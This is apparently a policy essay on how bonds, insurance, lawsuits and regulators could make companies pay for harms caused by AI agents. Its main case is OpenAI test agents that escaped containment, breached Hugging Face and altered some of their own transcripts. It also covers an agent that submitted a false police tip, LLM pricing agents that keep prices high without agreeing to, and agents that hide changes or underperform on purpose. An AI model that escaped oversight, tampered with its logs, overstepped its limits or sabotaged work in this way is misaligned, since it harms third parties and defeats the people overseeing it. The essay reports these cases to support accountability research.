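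Agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the reviewed transcripts, so a court or an insurer should check an agent's transcript against records the agent could not reach. The alterations investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but an opposing lawyer would certainly ask about the apparent conflict.

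### What a bond could have done

The clearest rule the agents broke was the test's instruction to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI had given that instruction to its own agents, so no outsider could claim for the breach. OpenAI had also assured the public that it tested models safely, but a program can't check such a general statement. Hugging Face had no part in the tests and therefore had no promise to enforce.

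A bond could protect third parties if OpenAI promised that no agent in an offline test would connect to an outside computer, and let any company whose computers such an agent entered file a claim. A program could check this from network records without considering the agent's motive. But OpenAI would hold most of those records, and Hugging Face didn't know whom to claim against until 20 July. If the bond had required claims within a week, it would have been too late by then to claim for a break-in on 11 July. OpenAI's security staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the internal network, but they would have had to file against their own employer.

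The promise would also have to define what counts as one violation. OpenAI would have owed a trivial sum at $2,000 per incident, but $1.4 million at $2,000 for each agent that took part. Deterring OpenAI might require more than either amount. Suppose stopping the tests in June would have cost it $5 million in delayed research, and outsiders had an even chance of proving that its agents had escaped. The bond would have to be at least $10 million to make stopping worthwhile.

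### What an insurer could have paid

For Hugging Face, the attack was a fairly ordinary cyber claim, because somebody had used stolen credentials to break into its systems. It could have claimed on 16 July, before anyone knew that the intruder was a set of test agents. Its costs included rebuilding the compromised machines and hiring forensic specialists, though its disclosure gives no figures. If those costs came to $300,000 and the policy had a $50,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $250,000 and could then try to recover that from OpenAI.

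Two kinds of policy wording could complicate an insurance claim by Hugging Face. A clause like Merck's, which required a malicious act, would leave open whether an agent trying to pass a test acts maliciously. A broad AI exclusion might also apply to an attack by somebody else's AI. Hugging Face's disclosure would then help the insurer, because it described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system.

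OpenAI would have a harder time claiming for its own losses. Its agents also compromised its internal systems, and it had to rebuild a cluster of machines, a database and storage. No outsider broke in, and OpenAI itself started the agents and gave them access to the software service through which they escaped, so an insurer could argue that this was a failed experiment rather than an intrusion. OpenAI could reply that it never permitted the agents to go beyond that service.

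If Hugging Face asked OpenAI for its $300,000, OpenAI's liability policy might well cover it. The policy would help much less if a state government sued. Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code bars insurance for fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws California is now using against OpenAI.

### What the states want

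State officials seem to have acted before any private claimant. On 3 August, 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena. Alabama and OpenAI agree about whose agents were responsible but dispute how much harm they caused. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the incident a "massive" data breach, whereas OpenAI says the agents obtained "limited internal data" from Hugging Face.

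California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither claim requires the state to prove what Hugging Face lost.

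The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27 publicly. That discrepancy may be the strongest support for the charge of misleading the public, even if it has little to do with Hugging Face.

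California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. As with the bond, the total depends on what counts as one violation:

| If the court counted | Violations | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
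| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person misled, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

None of these penalties would reimburse Hugging Face. Restitution returns money that a defendant improperly took from people, and Hugging Face's main loss was the cost of cleaning up.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. But if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Following common practice isn't a complete defence to negligence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible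 for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

### Could Hugging Face win a negligence case?

Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence that OpenAI was careless. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software service, yet security tests resumed two days later with some fixes in place. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

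It is less clear what OpenAI knew as a company. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board. OpenAI says the message board's existence wasn't apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. A claimant would argue the company should have passed the warning on. OpenAI could reply that nobody had enough of the information to predict an attack on a third party.

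Precautions raise a similar dispute. In OpenAI's later experiments, the software and instructions used in its products could cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests a cheap precaution was available. OpenAI would answer that it deliberately left such safeguards out because a test with them on wouldn't measure what the model can do. The claimant could accept that and still argue that a company testing dangerous models without safeguards needs much stronger containment.

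Even if Hugging Face proved carelessness, it would also have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty. If its loss was only financial, the economic loss rule could defeat the claim, although Hugging Face could argue that breaking into servers interferes with property. OpenAI could also blame the flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in the software service, which another company had developed. A jury might then divide the responsibility. With perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars at stake, Hugging Face could spend more on the case than it recovered.

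### The European dispute over research

Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The legal difficulty is the EU AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argued that it covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

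The exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market. That would help OpenAI most with the unreleased research model, which powered about 95 percent of the agents. It would help less with GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, although OpenAI was testing it without the usual safeguards. If the Commission accepted the distinction, it could have authority over GPT-5.6 Sol but not over the research model, which played the larger part in the attack.

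### Who should investigate?

METR had already described how outsiders could investigate an incident like this, and Wijk and colleagues call their work at OpenAI an "excellent precedent". They spent six days there and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material. Few victims could afford that analysis, and it may have cost more than Hugging Face lost.

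OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope left out how far the agents had compromised other systems, which an insurer would need to know to measure the loss. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which a court would need to know to decide whether OpenAI had been careless. The investigation was therefore much more useful for understanding the agents than for deciding what OpenAI owes.

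The investigators also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their concern is reasonable, because what a company discloses can be used against it in court. Boone notes that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its internal agents could disable monitoring. Yet the state says its subpoenas produced little beyond public information and redacted messages, so relying on lawsuits alone might leave the public knowing less.

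Aviation offers a compromise. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes whether or not the airline invites it. People suing for damages can use its investigators' factual reports as evidence, but the law bars the board's own report, including its conclusions about the cause. A similar body for AI could publish what an agent did and which warnings the company received, and leave a court to decide whether the company had been careless.

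## Which harms can none of the three make anyone pay for?

Hugging Face noticed the break-in, the agents had clearly violated their instructions, and OpenAI had enough money to pay for the damage. If any of these is missing, bonds, insurance and lawsuits may all fail. Pricing agents can overcharge customers without breaking a rule, a false tip to the police can go unnoticed for months, and a disaster can cost more than the company responsible is worth.

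### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Suppose two online shops sell similar coffee machines, and each lets an AI agent set its price. Each agent can see the other shop's price. If one cuts its price, the other soon follows, and both shops earn less. The agents may therefore learn to keep prices high without exchanging a message.

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with Q-learning, an older method in which a program starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. Their programs charged more than competing firms would, and responded to a price cut with several rounds of low prices. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and few real shops could run that many.

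Language models don't need that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with two agents running on GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and included nothing about cooperating with a rival.

The researchers' formula for customer demand shows why high prices are tempting. If each unit costs $1 to make, it gives these results for one round:

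| Situation | Price | Units sold per shop | Profit per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops compete | $1.47 | 47 | $22.30 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | $1.93 | 36 | $33.75 |
| One shop cuts its price to $1.65 | $1.65 and $1.93 | 63 and 21 | $41.15 and $19.50 |

The shop that cuts its price first gains $7.40 in that round. If the other shop retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, the first shop then loses $11.45 in every round until prices recover.

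The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. One warned the agents not to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets. With the first, prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose, and total profits came close to the maximum possible.

The agents also wrote down their plans, and 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. A later version of the study found similarly high prices with GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents in markets with several products divided the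 market between them.

It is less clear how often this happens outside simulations. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from Anthropic for building merchant agents, so smaller shops may soon follow. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience or in the data they can see, as they probably would in a real market.

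American competition law bans a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and European law bans agreements and "concerted practices". Both require some form of coordination because shops inevitably see their rivals' prices, and a judge can't realistically order them to ignore what they see. Without an agreement to cancel, the judge would have to decide the right price. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court said the process by which firms keep prices high just by watching each other is "not in itself unlawful". Shops that feed private data to the same pricing service are easier to sue, because a court may treat the shared service as evidence of an agreement.

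*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term autonomous algorithmic collusion for high prices that no human designed. Better records would do little to make anyone pay for it. The researchers had every price and plan, including the sentences about price wars, and none of it would prove an agreement. A bond could be slashed only if the agent broke a rule, and a rule against charging more than $1.47 would amount to price control. Ordinary insurance doesn't cover a customer who pays 46 cents too much.

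Prevention looks more promising. One position paper argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions. A regulator could run them against each other in simulated markets and refuse to certify those that reliably keep prices high. But Fish and colleagues changed prices considerably by rewording a few lines of instructions, so an agent's behavior under one set of instructions would be little evidence of its behavior under another. Blocking mergers would be cruder, but it would keep more competitors in the market and wouldn't require anyone to understand the agents.

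### Faults that appear only in the totals

Some faults become visible only when somebody counts many decisions. Suppose a bank's lending agent wrongly refuses 100 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants, and a faulty update raises that to 150. The update costs 50 people a loan, but all 150 refusals look alike. The chance that the update caused any particular refusal is one in three. If a fault multiplies the rate of bad outcomes by R, that chance is

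(R − 1) / R.

R has to be above 2 to meet the civil standard of more probable than not. At 1.5, all 150 applicants would lose in court, and the bank would pay nothing for the 50 refusals that the update caused. If the bank had refused 210 applicants after the update, all 210 might win, including the 100 it would have refused anyway.

American courts have used this arithmetic in cases about medicines. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk (*Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, on its return from the Supreme Court). Some courts distrust bare statistics even when the odds favour the claimant. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman off the road at night. Only one company had a licence to run buses on that street, but the Massachusetts court held that this didn't prove the bus belonged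 to that company.

An alternative is to pay each of the 150 applicants a third of the loss. Britain's highest court adopted a similar rule in 2006 for workers with an asbestos-related cancer who had been exposed by several employers. Within months, Parliament reversed it for that disease, so that a victim could recover full compensation from any one of the employers. Statistics carry more weight in discrimination law. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), US courts have been able to require an employer to justify a selection method if figures show that it disproportionately excludes one group, and the age claims against Workday rely on the same idea.

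Better records would help much more here than with pricing. If the bank keeps the applications and both versions of the agent, an investigator can run the 150 refused applications through the old version, which would be impossible with a human loan officer. The update probably harmed the applicants whom the old version accepts. The investigator would have to repeat each run because the answers vary by chance, but each applicant would get an estimate based on their own case rather than an average.

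Other harms are too diffuse for any record to identify a defendant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of American newsrooms closing under the combined effect of new business models, online advertising and social media algorithms. A court can't determine which company closed a newsroom. Trout works for the AI insurance company AIUC but concedes that insurance, which largely follows liability law, struggles with such harms too. Governments can respond by subsidising local news or regulating advertising.

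### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in its tip form with "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

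Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar incidents had minimal real-world impact.

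A program could easily have checked a promise not to submit forms on real websites. But the police couldn't claim on a bond for a breach they didn't know about, and they had no loss for an insurer or a court to compensate. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person, and they would still have had no reason to suspect an AI.

The police had the tip, which didn't show who sent it, and Anthropic had the model's transcript, which apparently nobody had checked for this. A label on the tip naming the agent and its operator would have connected the two records. Better records can therefore help with unnoticed harms, as long as the victim can see them or somebody else reads them.

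Searching agents' transcripts for harm is a large job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the only evidence is Anthropic's search of its own files with its own model.

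The deterrence formula shows how quickly low detection makes penalties impractical. The table gives the penalty needed to cancel a gain of $1,000, first with no wrongful convictions and then if one innocent operator in 1,000 has to pay:

| Chance of catching the fault | No wrongful convictions | One innocent operator in 1,000 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $10,101 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $111,111 |
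| 0.1% | $1 million | No penalty is enough |

In 1994, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging companies that report their own faults slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the penalty is $100,000 and the chance of detection is 1 percent, a company that stays silent expects to pay $1,000, so it does better by reporting the fault and paying $900. Deterrence hardly changes, and the victim finds out. The discount works only if the company knows about the fault, and $900 won't compensate anyone who was seriously harmed. At present, companies may well have an incentive to stay silent, since California's case against OpenAI relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures.

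The obvious alternative is a reporting duty. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, focused on liability instead. SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but the Philadelphia tip was almost certainly too minor to count as one.

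### Bad work that looks like an honest mistake

An agent can also leave evidence that makes a bad result look like an ordinary mistake when it had another cause. Anthropic describes case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. In some of these cases, the model pursued its own aim against the user's instructions.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's job includes claiming discounts for early payment. The wholesaler gets 1,000 invoices a year that each offer a $20 discount, and an honest agent misses 2 percent of the discounts, or 20 a year. If the agent misses 30, the wholesaler loses an extra $200. It probably won't notice, and it would have little evidence if it did, because an honest agent misses at least 30 in about one year out of 50.

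The operator could detect the problem much more easily, because across 500 customers it would see about 15,000 missed discounts instead of 10,000, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. The customers together lose an extra $100,000 a year, but only the operator has the figures to prove it, and it has little reason to look. An auditor could check by planting invoices with known discounts, provided the agent can't distinguish them from real ones.

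Pooled records and planted invoices show how often the agent fails but not why. The reason hardly matters for compensation, because a performance guarantee can pay out whether the agent was careless, confused or working towards something else. It matters much more for prevention, because a developer that mistakes deliberate underperformance for a lack of skill may train the model to find discounts better, which wouldn't solve the problem.

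### When the loss is larger than the company

Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyses what happens when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose the bookkeeping operator is worth $1 million, and a faulty update could cost its customers $10 million. Testing each update properly would cost $50,000 a year and cut the annual chance of such a loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. For now, this example ignores the liability caps in the operator's contracts.

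| | Without testing | With testing | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to customers | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Most the operator can expect to pay | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The testing's value to society is twice its cost, but its value to the operator is only a fifth of its cost. The operator would need assets of $5 million for testing to pay for itself. That threshold falls to $2.5 million under a negligence rule, because an operator that tests its updates isn't careless and would pay nothing even if a disaster happened.

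The same operator has little reason to insure itself. Full cover would cost at least $200,000 a year, most of it to cover losses that its customers would otherwise bear. If the law made insurance compulsory and the insurer could see whether the operator tested its updates, testing would cut the basic premium by $100,000, so the operator would spend the $50,000 on it. Compulsory insurance can therefore restore the incentive to test, but only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones.

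Trout asked in 2025 whether the leading AI companies could pay a $20 billion award, roughly the most commercial insurers cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. OpenAI expected $13 billion of revenue for 2025, but its projections implied it could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026.

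Trout concludes that the race for market share distorts these companies' decisions more than a shortage of assets does, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. This thought experiment rests only on intuition, but it suggests that making a company able to pay won't necessarily make it careful.

### Punitive damages for near misses

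No company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that a developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets once damages would bankrupt it and exhaust its insurance. Weil would treat advanced AI development like blasting with dynamite, where the company pays for accidents even if it was careful. He would also have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked an uninsurable disaster.

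Suppose releasing a model without certain tests creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million. The release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million accident that reveals the same danger. To make the developer face the $10 million in advance, a court would have to add punitive damages of

$10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion.

Courts would probably resist an award a thousand times larger than the loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening and causes a $1 million loss, a ninefold award means the developer expects to pay only $90,000 for a $10 million risk. A claimant could argue that the ratio should also count the harm that might have happened, which the Court considered in an earlier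 case. But the jury would then need to estimate the chance of the disaster, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that money is available to pay court awards and insurers have a reason to inspect developers beforehand. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule.

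For the attack on Hugging Face, ordinary damages would cover the cleanup, while the proposal's punitive damages could reflect what similar agents might have done to a hospital or a power grid. Detailed transcripts would help a court decide how close the agents had come to worse harm. The approach fails if the first serious accident is itself the disaster, with no smaller case before it.

A supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that even a company that bears the full cost of its own accidents will do too little safety research, because the research benefits every developer, including those that didn't pay for it. Public funding would address that shortfall more directly than damages.

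### The nuclear model

When the US government first allowed commercial nuclear power, electricity companies largely stayed out because they couldn't buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created an insurance system and capped what each operator could owe. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the current figures:

| Source of money after one accident | Amount |
|---|---|
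| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| $158 million from each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge on the reactors' payments | About $750 million |
| Total, and cap on the industry's liability | About $16.3 billion |

Reactor owners pay their share only after an accident, including one at somebody else's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others operate. If the losses exceed the cap, Congress has to consider further relief, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*.

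Trout regards nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Insurers also inspect each plant and charge riskier ones more. However, the maximum cover they offer has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation, which suggests that their confidence is limited.

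For AI, Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance each for named catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout expects ordinary insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The developers would therefore have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would make insurers cover them jointly. Engineers on loan from the developers could help the mutual judge the risks.

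The main obstacle to copying the nuclear system is that there are so few AI developers. A contribution of $158 million from each of 95 reactors raises $15 billion, but five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each to raise the same amount. An accident that exposed a weakness in every company's models would also cause correlated losses, as CrowdStrike's update did, and might leave some developers unable to pay when the money was due.

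### Selling the risk to investors

A 2026 proposal for "AI risk bonds" would instead raise the money in financial markets. Unlike the bonds that operators post, these are loans from investors to a developer, held in escrow. If a specified bad event happens, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest.

The interest rate puts a price on the risk. Suppose a safe investment pays 4 percent, and investors see a 2 percent chance of losing their whole stake within a year. Even if they don't mind risk, they will want a return of

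1.04 / 0.98 − 1 ≈ 6.1 percent.

If investors put the chance at 5 percent, they will want about 9.5 percent interest a year. Persuading them that the chance is 2 percent rather than 5 would save the developer about $3.4 million a year on a $100 million bond. Independent auditors would assess the developer's safety practices so investors wouldn't have to.

The money is certain to exist, which is an advantage over suing a bankrupt company. But the proposal lets each developer define the event that triggers payment, and relies on investors to demand more interest if the definition is vague or narrow. Somebody would still have to show that the event happened and that the developer's AI caused it, unless the trigger was a simple measurement. By the proposal's own account, nobody outside a company can estimate these risks in advance, so it is hard to see why the interest rate would be accurate.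 The $100 million would also cover very little of a trillion-dollar disaster.

### Can insurers make AI safer?

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that any of this will make developers more careful, because a similar plan failed in cybersecurity. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to expand the cyber insurance market, hoping that insurers would learn which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them.

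Cyber insurers mostly ended up setting premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They checked security with questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company encrypted its data, but the answer didn't show whether it had done so properly. An insurer that paid for thorough inspections risked losing customers to cheaper rivals. Some insurers avoided collecting detailed reports after an attack because people suing the policyholder might obtain them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder, since there is less data and even the developers don't fully know how to make their systems safe.

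Their argument applies to the operator that might test its updates. If its premium depends only on its revenue, testing doesn't lower it, so compulsory insurance compensates victims without preventing any accidents.

Trout replies that a premium based on size still makes it more expensive to deploy AI widely, which discourages reckless expansion even if it doesn't reward careful testing. Trout adds that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack a particular safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor login standard. Trout also notes that cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, they paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims.

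The last reply misses the objection, because Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent, and Trout admits that the totals are weak evidence of whether insurers price each company accurately. The example of multi-factor login is better, but an insurer can require a safeguard only after somebody has worked out what it should be. Comments published as the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) add that insurance is unlikely to change companies' behaviour unless the companies are liable.

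Insurers' conduct in 2026 gives Schwarcz and Wolff some support. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the industry as "regulating by withdrawal" because it is excluding AI risks rather than setting safety standards. This is consistent with Trout's argument that useful cover for catastrophes won't appear unless governments require it.

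Even a well-designed requirement could cover losses only up to a limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private insurers could, with difficulty, absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, and calls anything much larger almost uninsurable. Beyond that, only a government could compensate the victims. Trout suggests charging developers in advance for this protection, based on their risk, and spending the money on safety. No payment could make up for the worst disasters that AI researchers discuss, so governments would have to prevent them.

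Reports of smaller accidents could help insurers and regulators act before a disaster, though better records wouldn't provide the money to pay for one afterward. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require such reports and safety audits now, without waiting for insurers to collect the data. In cybersecurity, California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report stolen personal data, but it took until 2022 for Congress to pass one requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents.
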